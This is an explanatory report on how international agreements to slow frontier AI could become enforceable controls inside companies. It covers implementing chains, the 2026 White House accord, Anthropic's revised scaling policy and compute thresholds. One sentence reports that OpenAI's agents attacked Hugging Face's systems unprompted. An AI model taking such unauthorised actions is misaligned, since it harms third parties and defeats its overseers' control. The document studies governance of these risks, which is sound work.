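# Turning International Agreements to Slow AI Development into Enforceable Controls Inside AI Companies

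## What a slowdown agreement is and how it would reach a company

A slowdown agreement is a commitment between governments to slow the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Private companies build nearly all of these models, so a commitment signed by governments would have to reach the engineers, managers and security staff who decide what a company's computers do. News reports up to early December 2026 show no government that has made such a commitment, but there are many proposals, including some made during 2026 by the heads of AI companies.

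### What sets it apart from similar arrangements

The strictest form of slowdown is a halt, which stops frontier development altogether. US Representative Yassamin Ansari called for one in November 2026, when she urged Congress to "pause advanced AI development with urgency" and ban artificial superintelligence, according to the US broadcaster VOA. A halt is simpler for a company to apply because it treats every large training job the same way. A slowdown allows some work, so somebody has to set the amount and judge each request against it.

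A company can also slow its own AI development. Anthropic, which develops Claude, moved the start of pretraining (the first large training run) for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, presents the delay as an experiment and makes no permanent commitment to it. Governments and other companies cannot stop Anthropic from ending the delay whenever it likes.

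A pact among companies goes further. The law firm Holland & Knight uses the term "pacing agreements" for coordinated commitments among AI laboratories to slow down until safety research catches up. In the United States such a pact may be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids agreements among competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a court could treat a joint promise to develop more slowly as a restriction of output. If the court found that the pact had no purpose other than restricting output, a safety motive would probably not make it legal. Some legislators want a pact anyway. In September 2026 the lead sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI called on the laboratories to establish a mutually agreed pacing framework at once (New York State Assembly, 2026). A law that ordered each company to slow down would avoid much of the antitrust problem, because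 the companies would be obeying a statute rather than making an agreement with one another.

Safety standards are harder to separate from a slowdown, because a demanding standard slows every company that cannot yet meet it. A standard sets conditions that a model or a company must meet, such as tests for dangerous abilities or protection against theft, and a company that meets them may go as fast as it wants. The difference is that under a slowdown agreement, the authorities could tell a company to wait even if it had passed every safety check.

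### An invented clause and an invented company

A training run is a computation that sets or changes a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how the model responds. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and the total number used in a training run measures the run's size. Post-training is the training that follows the first large run. It includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and its scores guide further changes to its parameters.

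The example that follows is invented. Suppose that a treaty contains the clause "Each Party shall slow the development of frontier AI", and that the parties then give it numbers, as some draft treaties do. In the first year no model may take more than 10^26 FLOP to train. The ceiling doubles every year, and any model above 10^25 FLOP needs approval. (Doubling is a slowdown only if training runs would otherwise have grown faster than that.)

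Lab A, a fictional company, asks to train a model with 8×10^25 FLOP. This is eight times the approval threshold and 20 percent below the ceiling. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. By that rule, Lab A's request corresponds to a model with one trillion parameters trained on about 13 trillion tokens. Some months later, Lab A wants to add 3×10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning. Each computation would fit under the ceiling alone, but together they total 1.1×10^26 FLOP, which is 10 percent over the first year's ceiling and well within the second year's.

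### From the treaty to the company's computers

Lab A is not a party to the treaty, so the clause can reach it only through a chain of six links, and something can be lost at each link.

1. The agreement. Governments settle the promise here, and what they can lose is its meaning. "Slow" has no unit. One government could count the computation that goes into training and another the number of models on sale, and both could report that they had complied.

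2. The implementing law, which is national law that turns a state's treaty obligation into duties on companies and people. A legislature may pass it late or never. It may also draw the duty too narrowly: if the law covers only models that a company offers to the public, Lab A can train a model of any size and keep it for its own researchers.

3. The national authority, the government body that applies the implementing law to companies. If it has only the power to fine, it will act when the model already exists. It also needs staff who can check an estimate of FLOP, or it will have to accept Lab A's figure.

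4. The control, a procedure or technical restriction inside the company that prevents or detects a breach. The duty can easily get stuck in the legal department. Lab A's lawyers may know all about the 10^25 threshold while the software that assigns jobs to chips still accepts a job of any size from anyone with an account. A control that works has an owner, meaning a named person who answers for it, and a trigger, meaning a measurable event or value that makes it apply. Often it also has an approval gate, a point at which work may not proceed without recorded permission.

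5. The audit record: evidence, kept so that others can check it, of what the company did, when, and on whose authority. Without one, Lab A may obey the rule and be unable to prove it. Partial records are a subtler problem. If the logs cover the first run and omit the reinforcement learning, the file shows 8×10^25 FLOP for a model that took 1.1×10^26.

6. Inspection, in which someone from outside compares the record with what the company's machines did. An inspector who sees only the files that Lab A picks out can confirm very little. The findings also have to travel back up the chain. If the national authority keeps them confidential, the other parties to the treaty have only a government's word that Lab A stayed under the ceiling.

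These losses are likely to accumulate. A legislature that wants to protect its industry and a company in a hurry both have reason to prefer the less demanding interpretation of an unclear duty, and each step starts from the interpretation adopted at the previous one.

National laws and company controls can exist without a treaty. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, argues that "mutually binding agreements with real teeth" are probably out of reach for the two countries at present, and that the most consequential decisions will be made within each country. He proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each side reduces risk for its own reasons and the two exchange testing methods. If he is right, laws and company controls may come years before any treaty. A later agreement could then build on them, although each country would have designed its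 own around different definitions.

### The companies' proposals

In late July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a short statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". Chief executives and chief scientists were among them, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and the number of signatures soon passed 1,200. The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. Fortune (2026) found the wording careful and slightly vague. The request is modest. It seeks the means to slow down later and, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, does not call for a stop or a pause. The employees turned to a government because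 competition kept any single laboratory from slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Six weeks later one of the chief executives went further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the industry must improve its models more slowly, for two reasons. AI systems had begun to do a growing share of the work of building their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. And in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had, without being asked to, attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were so weak that researchers could learn little from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He thought current models were worth studying, and that an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk.

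His plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

- Each frontier company gives embedded evaluators, outside examiners with continuing, employee-like access, the chance to check its safety practices. Anthropic committed itself to this step alone.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where antitrust law stands in the way.
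- The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Only the third step could produce a slowdown agreement as defined here, and it is the least developed. Holland & Knight notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX backed the call on the day it appeared.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) turned to national legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He again called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and set out five principles for a law. Companies would assess a new frontier model's risks when they start training it, when they start using it internally, and when they release it. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test and audit the models, and regulators could block a release or a training run. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory. Developers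 would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to advance the next frontier models, though they could use it for safety work sooner. Regulators would stop the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Diario TI reports that Amodei prefers such thresholds to caps on computing power but proposes no values for them. The invented treaty clause uses the kind of cap he likes less, but its ceiling in FLOP lets Lab A work out in advance whether a run is allowed.

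Anthropic's own trial version of the waiting period lasts 14 days (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*). The gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 days gives some indication of how far a company will go while its competitors are under no such rule.

Critics have faulted the plan both for regulating too heavily and for being too weak. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that heavy regulation would stifle new companies and so protect Anthropic and other incumbents. Amodei would apply the law only to frontier companies, which partly answers this objection, but a new company would still face the full burden once it reached the frontier. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger thezvi, considers the plan too weak. It argues that Anthropic speeds up the race by trying to lead it, and that the safety practices Anthropic hopes others will copy are "woefully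 inadequate".

### What the governments have agreed

Diplomacy between the United States and China has dealt with communication, testing and military use. On 25 September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a bilateral channel for reporting incidents. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's term for AI. China's State Council confirmed both the next day in nearly the same words, but used "AI" instead, according to the quotations in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The dialogue is meant to "exchange views on risks and benefits". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. By mid-November the channel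 was still not operating, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), which relied on Reuters.

In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, and warned against illusions about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included this, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or who would monitor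 it. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) says the leaders also agreed to "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. That report comes from a news aggregator and does not specify the guardrails.

Neither government has shown interest in slowing AI development. Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, and in September he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. After Shenzhen, Bessent said the military understanding had no bearing on the competition for AI supremacy, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

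The evidence on the Chinese side is more indirect. According to the state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control", but the remark does not address the pace of development. The Global Times, a state-run newspaper, was sharper, calling Amodei's September proposal an attempt "to curb China's AI development", as quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Amodei does want to keep advanced chips from China while seeking its cooperation on safety, and a Chinese official could reasonably ask what China would gain from slowing down on those terms.

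Countries have been slow to agree even on the narrower subject of autonomous weapons, which they have discussed for well over a decade. On 21 November, countries at a United Nations conference agreed to spend two more years working on a possible accord but did not commit to binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

The next occasion for Trump and Xi to meet is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. In July, Patrick (2026) reported in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, citing unnamed sources, that Washington had trimmed the summit's agenda. Xi's attendance is uncertain. Trump told Fox News that Xi would attend, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026), but on 4 December he told journalists only that China would be represented in some form,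 according to *Τραμπ* on the Greek site myportal.gr.

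## Why vague commitments resist enforcement

A hypothetical clause such as "Each Party shall slow the development of frontier AI" would be close to unenforceable, even though it goes further than anything governments have signed so far because "shall" creates a duty.

Four defects can make a commitment hard to enforce. It may have no binding verb, so nobody has promised anything. It may have no measurable content, so nobody can tell whether a party did what it promised. It may name no responsible person, so everyone at Lab A can assume that a colleague is dealing with it. And it may give nobody the authority to decide that a breach has happened. Repairing one defect leaves the others in place. "Lab A shall train no model above 10^26 FLOP" has a binding verb and a number, but if only Lab A counts the FLOP, Lab A also decides whether it has kept the rule.

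### Obligation, precision and delegation

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) rates international rules on three dimensions. Obligation is how strongly a rule legally binds the parties. Precision is how unambiguously it defines the conduct it requires, permits or forbids. Delegation is how much authority third parties, such as courts, have to interpret the rule, apply it, settle disputes and perhaps make further rules. Each is a matter of degree, and drafters can set each separately. In the table, the first five ratings come from Abbott and colleagues, and the last two apply their scale to the invented clause and to a US accord of September 2026.

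| Instrument | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Trade Organization agreements | High | High | High |
| European competition rules in the Treaty of Rome | High | Low | High |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer (1987) | High | High | Low |
| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer (1985) | High | Low | Low |
| Helsinki Final Act on European security (1975) | Low | High | Low |
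| Invented slowdown clause | High | Low | Low |
| White House accord (2026) | Low | Low | Low |

Three of the four defects each correspond to a low rating on one of the scheme's dimensions. The fourth, the lack of a responsible person, has no counterpart, probably because the scheme describes rules between states, and a state has a government to answer for it. A slowdown agreement also has to apply to whoever at Lab A can stop a job on the company's chips.

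Low precision does the most harm when delegation is also low. The Sherman Act's ban on conspiracies "in restraint of trade" is about as vague as "slow", yet it works because American courts have spent more than a century deciding what it covers. There is seldom such a court between states, and Abbott and colleagues observe that the actors a vague rule is meant to govern usually end up interpreting it. *The Concept of International Delegation* adds that more precision can mean less delegation, since a very precise rule may leave the third party little to decide. Drafters who cannot agree on what "slow" means could therefore appoint somebody to define it, but the invented clause neither defines the word nor appoints anyone to do so.

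Abbott and colleagues think that for most rules, general wording gives actors room to interpret the rule in their own interest. They also cite a US State Department manual, which says that very general undertakings with no criteria for performance frequently reflect an intent not to be legally bound. A lawyer could use that reasoning to weaken even the "shall" in the invented clause. A vague rule can still restrain people more than a precise one if they want to obey it. In Abbott and colleagues' example, drivers who normally travel at 50 miles per hour take "drive slowly" to mean 40, while a speed limit of 55 would not slow them at all. Similarly, a conscientious AI company might respond to a vague appeal, while a compute ceiling above every company's plans would change nothing.

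### Why nobody could breach the invented clause

The clause requires parties to "slow" AI development but does not say slower than what. Suppose the largest training run in one country used 5×10^25 FLOP in the year before the treaty and 2×10^26 in the year after. Another party complains about the fourfold increase. The government replies that its companies had been planning a tenfold increase, so it has slowed them down.

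On this reading, the government has complied whenever observed growth is lower than it would have been without the treaty. Outsiders can estimate observed growth, at least roughly, but nobody can observe what growth would have been without the treaty. The government is better placed than anyone to produce a figure for that, and it can always name one higher than the observed growth.

If the other parties reject the figure, the government can switch from FLOP to another measure, such as the number of models released. It can also argue that "development" means research into new methods, not training a larger version of an existing design. A company slightly behind the leaders can claim that its models are not frontier AI. The clause also has no date, so a government that intends to slow down in ten years has not yet broken it.

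International law requires states to perform their treaties in good faith, so a government that announced it would never slow AI development would be in breach. Without such an announcement, it is hard to identify any conduct that the clause clearly rules out.

An official with only the same vague clause to work from would have no basis for approving or refusing Lab A's run of 8×10^25 FLOP. Lab A could postpone the run by a week and report that it had slowed down. Because the clause sets no limit, the official would also have no reason to add the later 3×10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning to the run's total.

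### The White House accord, phrase by phrase

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It deals with safety but contains no promise to slow down. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The accord is still the best available example of how AI companies and a government write a commitment together, and a slowdown accord drafted in the same style would have the same weaknesses.

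The accord describes four layers of controls and audits:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release, and that keep them from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

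The sentence that introduces the four layers begins "we believe each company should implement". Connor Martin, a former deputy director of the US committee that reviews foreign investment, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that any government lawyer would strike "believe" and "should" from an agreement with a company, because nobody could show statements using them to be false. A signatory that builds none of the layers may still sincerely believe that it should. Newspapers disagreed on how strong the commitment was. Republic World reported in *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* that the document "mandates" the layers, while Hindustan Times wrote in *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* that companies "are expected" to put them in place.

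The controls must be "robust", but robustness has no standard unit of measurement. Companies should also "partner with" an outside auditor or evaluator, and informed readers already disagree about what this commits them to. Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, writes that the companies committed to embedding outside experts who could blow the whistle. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies also described an evaluator inside the companies, in WBOI's *Takeaways from Trump's summit with AI leaders* (2026). The published wording requires only "independent assessments", which a consultancy could complete in one two-week visit a year. As the National Law Review notes, the accord also lacks rules on an auditor's qualifications, independence and methods, and does not require anyone to publish the results.

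Martin treats the word "will" as the one exception to the noncommittal language. It appears near the end, where the companies "will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices". This binds them to meetings, at intervals they choose, about standards they will write themselves.

A later sentence comes closer to a promise, calling the controls and audits critical and ending "each of our companies are committed to doing this". "Committed" is stronger than "believe", but "this" refers to the four layers, which are vague. The accord gives tasks to a team, an auditor and a committee but makes no individual responsible for any layer. The National Law Review notes that nothing prescribes what the committee must do when an auditor finds a serious problem. The commitment also does not cover the whole industry. The chief executive of Microsoft and the founder of Amazon attended the meeting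 but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times.

A regulator may still be able to judge a breach. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) found no stated consequences for a company that ignores it. However, Mehta pointed out that the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair and deceptive business practices, and that it may treat a company's failure to keep a public promise as deception. This route depends on how precise the promise is. It would be easy to make a case against a company that never hired a promised auditor, but much harder to make one against a company that sincerely described its weak controls as robust.

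Nine weeks after the signing, the two sides made some of the terms more precise. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The first deadline is precise enough to be breached, since a company without an auditor on 1 January will have missed it. For the fourth layer, the drafters returned to softer language, writing that each company "will aim to" have its board committee meet by the end of January.

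### The test for foreign investment agreements

Martin measures the accord against a standard from his former job. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States reviews foreign investments for national security risks, and it often negotiates agreements in which private companies promise to take or avoid certain actions. By law, these agreements must be effective, verifiable, monitorable, and enforceable. Complying with the agreement must reduce the risk, outsiders must be able to confirm that the company is complying and keep checking, and someone must be able to act if the company stops complying.

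The accord's results on this test are mixed. Its effectiveness depends on how much the signatories have to change. The newsletter AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* argues that they all had safety teams, external evaluations and board oversight already, so they promised roughly what they were doing anyway. But the newsletter is hostile to the companies, and having a safety team is a lower standard than having an auditor who tests whether the team's controls work. Since December, outsiders have been able to verify a few items, such as the hiring of an auditor. Continued monitoring is weaker, because the reports go to the board committee and no government agency has to see them. The only route to enforcement is through the Federal Trade Commission.

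Martin's central objection concerns incentives. He expects companies to slow down for safety only if safety failures cost them more than racing ahead earns. He cites a Reuters report on a leaked Anthropic filing that showed an operating loss of $8 billion on revenue of $4.6 billion in 2025. A company in that position has a strong reason to choose the cheapest interpretation of "robust". The foreign investment committee has leverage that the White House did not use, because companies sign its agreements to get the government's permission for a transaction. A slowdown agreement would give a national authority the same kind of leverage if Lab A needed the authority's permission before a large training run.

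A precise commitment also fails the test if it is not obligatory. In June 2026 Trump ordered the National Security Agency and other bodies to develop a classified test of AI models' cyber skills. He also told them to decide how skilled a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", which the government would review before release. The scheme has a measurable trigger and an expert body to apply it, but it is voluntary, and Just Security argues that it therefore cannot bind "the developer who would rather not be bound".

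### How companies treated earlier promises

The accord followed a set of voluntary safety commitments that seven companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made to the Biden White House in July 2023. O'Brien and Miller noted at the time that some of these commitments called for outside oversight without specifying who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. More companies joined later.

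*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani, 2025) turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and used it to score 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over half. Companies scored worst on the security of model weights, the parameters a thief would need to run a stolen model. The average there was 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

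These figures measure disclosure, so a company with excellent security that publishes nothing about it would score zero, the same as a company with no security. This is a real limit of the study, and it exists because the commitments did not require companies to keep or publish evidence. The commitments were also imprecise, so the researchers had to write their own specific criteria, and a company that disliked its grade could answer that it had never agreed to them.

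At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies went further and promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In its framework, each company would set its own thresholds at which a model's risks became intolerable. In the extreme case, the company would not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

By late 2025, twelve companies had published frontier safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray, Campos and Papadatos, 2025) assessed all twelve against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that combined the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 52 percent. One of the most common gaps was the lack of a stated capability threshold for pausing development. Such a threshold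 is the part of the Seoul promise closest to a slowdown. The criteria are more demanding than the text the companies signed, so the scores measure the quality of the frameworks more than whether the companies kept their word.

Together, the two studies suggest that companies mostly do what an outsider can check on a given date, such as publishing a document, and do much less when they decide the content themselves. Neither study can show what the companies would have done if they had made no promises.

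Part of this voluntary system has since moved closer to law. The European Union's AI Act has a code of practice that developers of general-purpose models can sign to show how they comply. In *The Week in AI Governance*, thezvi reported that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and others had signed the code or said they would, that xAI accepted only the safety chapter, and that Meta refused. He thought the code considerably strengthened the companies' earlier commitments because it introduced an enforcement mechanism. Companies that had readily signed general promises became more selective once a regulator was involved in enforcing them.

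### How Anthropic changed its pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy made a fairly precise promise, but nobody outside the company could hold it to the terms. The first version, from September 2023, defined levels of model capability and the safeguards each level required. Anthropic pledged to pause training more powerful models if its models advanced faster than its safeguards. The pledge had a trigger and a consequence, unlike the White House commitments of the same year. But Anthropic ran the tests, interpreted the results and could rewrite the policy.

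In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy dropped the pledge to pause whenever adequate safeguards were missing, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* and Transformer in *The end of voluntary pauses*. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Whether it must pause now also depends on how fast other companies are moving, and the policy does not put a number on "significant". The policy therefore does not require a pause in a close race, when one would matter most to everyone else.

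A serious argument for the change is that if one careful company stops and the others continue, the frontier moves at almost the same speed and less careful companies lead it. That is also a reason to want a rule that binds all the companies at once, which Amodei asked for later that year. The argument also means that a company's own pledge to pause is weak evidence of what it will do when its rivals catch up. In February, Anthropic replaced its promise rather than breaking it, and no one had the standing to object.

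### A pause with a blurred edge

The United States has once before paused a line of research while officials worked out rules for it. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties, and some virologists were using it to study how a virus might become more dangerous to people. In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses that researchers could reasonably expect to make the virus more harmful, or more transmissible among mammals through the air. It asked scientists with existing grants to stop voluntarily.

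Most of these laboratories depended on federal money, which gave the government an effective way to enforce the pause. But it was hard to determine which experiments the pause covered, because that depended on forecasting their results, and scientists run experiments because they do not know the results. According to McNeil's *A Federal Ban on Making Lethal Viruses Is Lifted* in the New York Times (2017), the pause halted 21 projects, and over the next three years the National Institutes of Health (NIH) made exceptions for ten of them, five on influenza and five on MERS. These numbers are consistent with either a pause that was too broad at first or officials who were too generous afterwards.

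In 2016 NIH officials tried to make the pause's boundary more precise when they considered whether it covered work on bat coronaviruses by EcoHealth Alliance, a New York organisation with partners in Wuhan. They agreed that the work could continue if the researchers would stop and report at once when a modified virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. In 2021 the NIH said that EcoHealth had failed to report such a result promptly, which EcoHealth disputed. The disagreement was about a measurement and the date of a report, whereas under the original wording it would have been about what a scientist had reasonably anticipated.

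In December 2017 the government replaced the pause with case-by-case review. Before funding research that might create enhanced pathogens capable of causing a pandemic, the Department of Health and Human Services would have a panel examine the proposal. But which proposals qualified still depended on what someone could reasonably anticipate, and the funding agency decided which ones to send to the panel. The agency sent only a handful over the next five years. Neither the pause nor the review covered privately funded research.

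The comparison favours rules about inputs for Lab A, because its engineers can calculate the FLOP for a planned training run before they start. If the rule instead covered any model "reasonably anticipated" to have dangerous abilities, Lab A, like the virologists, would have to make a forecast, and it would be making it about its own product.

### The case for vagueness

Governments often have good reasons to leave a commitment vague. Abbott and Snidal (2000) argue in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* that states, firms and activists often prefer softer arrangements, with less precision, weaker obligations or less delegation, and that these can be the better solution in some circumstances. The most obvious advantage is that governments will sign. A country that would refuse a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP might accept a duty to slow down, and would then have to argue about the means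 rather than the principle. Vague terms also let governments adjust as they learn more. Nobody knows whether training compute will still be a good measure of danger in five years, and a treaty that fixed the wrong number could be difficult to amend.

States usually use this room by adopting a framework convention, a treaty that states a general aim and leaves the specific duties to later protocols. The ozone treaties are the most encouraging example. The Vienna Convention of 1985 was binding, but most of its commitments were general exhortations. Two years later the Montreal Protocol added detailed rules, and the parties afterwards set up a procedure for dealing with non-compliance. Abbott and colleagues think this procedure seems to have had some effect on behaviour. The same method took much longer in climate policy. The framework convention of 1992 let countries weigh their "national and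 regional development priorities" before acting. The Kyoto Protocol, which set numerical targets for industrial countries, followed in 1997 and entered into force in 2005 without the United States.

Defenders of the White House accord can make a similar case. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, regards it as a mostly positive step towards a standard of self-regulation, although he thinks it leaves questions open. The signatories wrote that it "may make sense to codify" the four layers in law, and the dates agreed in December show that a vague text can become more precise within weeks. More detail may follow. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a federal task force announced in October has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so its report is due around the beginning of February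 2027.

A later government can also cancel the measures meant to back up voluntary commitments. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 pledges, told Sanger that the Biden administration had known voluntary promises would not be enough and had therefore added an executive order. Trump cancelled the order after he took office, which left the pledges without their planned second stage.

How much this matters depends on why parties fail to comply. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) argued that states generally intend to keep their treaties, and that most failures result from ambiguous treaty language, governments' lack of capacity to carry out what they promised, and the time that social and economic changes take, rather than from cheating. It proposed managing compliance by clarifying the text, sharing information and helping parties that struggle, with sanctions in a minor role. On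 this view, if Lab A left its 3×10^25 of reinforcement learning out of the total, the most likely explanation would be that nobody had told it whether post-training counts, and an authoritative answer would solve the problem.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) replied in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* that the high rate of compliance proves less than it seems to, because many treaties require little more than states would have done anyway. The measure that matters is depth, meaning how far a treaty moves states from what they would otherwise do. A party gains more by breaking a deeper agreement while the others comply, so deeper agreements need more enforcement.

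The AI evidence mostly supports the second view. A frontier company can easily publish a framework or hire an auditor, so keeping such promises would not show how it would behave under a ceiling that made it give up a year's lead. Anthropic changed its pledge when keeping it threatened to become a serious burden. Chayes and Chayes are still right about part of the problem, since a company that wants to comply also needs to know what counts as compliance. But clarification helps only parties that want clarity, and Abbott and colleagues think vague treaty language is usually deliberate.

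A delay between a convention and its protocol would set back efforts to slow AI. If the largest training runs grow fourfold each year, they would grow sixteenfold in even the two years that separated Vienna and Montreal, and companies would have built their data centres before anyone knew the limit. A framework convention could reduce the damage by setting a date for the first protocol and a provisional ceiling that takes effect if the parties miss that date. Governments that wanted a vague convention because it committed them to nothing would probably resist both provisions.

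## Turning "slow down" into measurable triggers

Company staff can apply a limit only if they can tell at the time whether a piece of work falls under it, so the invented clause needs to replace "slow" with something measurable. Researchers and commentators have suggested at least six measures, which differ mainly in how early anyone can know the value and how easily a company could keep it low while its models kept improving.

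| What the rule limits | What someone measures | When the value is known | Who can check it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Operations used to train a model | As an estimate before the run, more exactly afterwards | The company, its cloud provider, or an inspector with job logs | The same FLOP buys more ability every year |
| Post-training compute | Operations used to change an existing model | Before each run, but runs are frequent | The same people, if records link each run to a model | Many small runs add up, and some of the work may not count as training |
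| Measured capability | Scores on tests | After at least part of the training | Anyone with the model and good tests | Tests miss abilities, and a company can influence its scores |
| AI's share of AI research | The part of the research that AI systems do | Afterwards, from work records | People with access to internal records | Nobody has an agreed unit |
| Unsupervised agent time | Time since a person last reviewed an agent's work | Continuously | People with access to the agents' logs | A hasty review restarts the clock |
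| Kinds of research | The subject and purpose of a project | When a researcher proposes it | Expert reviewers and interviewers | The boundary depends on judgement |

### Why most proposals count compute

Compute is a popular trigger because engineers know early how much a training run will use. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) would prefer to limit what a trained system can do, but they write in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that nobody can confidently predict this before training. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, a cloud provider might also be able to confirm how much compute was used without seeing a developer's code or data. The study adds that training runs that use more compute cost more, so a compute limit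 falls on the developers with the most money.

They describe two ways to estimate it. The first starts from the model, as in the rule of thumb that gave Lab A one trillion parameters and about 13 trillion tokens. The second starts from the hardware and multiplies the number of chips by their speed, the share of that speed they achieve, and the running time. Suppose Lab A has 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and achieves 40 percent of that speed. At that rate, 8×10^25 FLOP would take about 117 days. If the logs showed those chips working on the model for 161 days, the hardware estimate would be 1.1×10^26 FLOP, and Lab A would have to explain the extra 3×10^25 FLOP.

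This comparison works only for chips the authority knows about. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, treat the search for undeclared computing as a separate task from checking what a company has declared. They also warn that a verified limit may still miss its purpose. An inspector could prove that a model used fewer than a given number of operations without learning whether the model was dangerous.

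### The draft treaty's numbers

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, which wants governments to prevent superintelligence until developers can build it safely. Their draft treaty would halt the advance of general AI capabilities, so its limits are far below what a slowdown would need. It has three compute thresholds and a limit on hardware:

- 10^22 FLOP is the Monitored Threshold. A government must report any larger training run before it starts, and the run needs approval and may use only listed techniques.
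- 10^23 FLOP is the Strict Post-training Threshold, above which the draft bans post-training runs. The drafters aimed it at models that existed before the treaty.
- 10^24 FLOP is the Strict Threshold, above which the draft bans training runs altogether, apart from exceptions for activities such as safety evaluations and medical technology.
- 16 H100-equivalents is the largest group of chips that may stay outside a declared, monitored facility. One H100-equivalent is the computing speed of one H100. Memory counts too, so a group with more than 1,280 gigabytes is over the limit even if it is slow.

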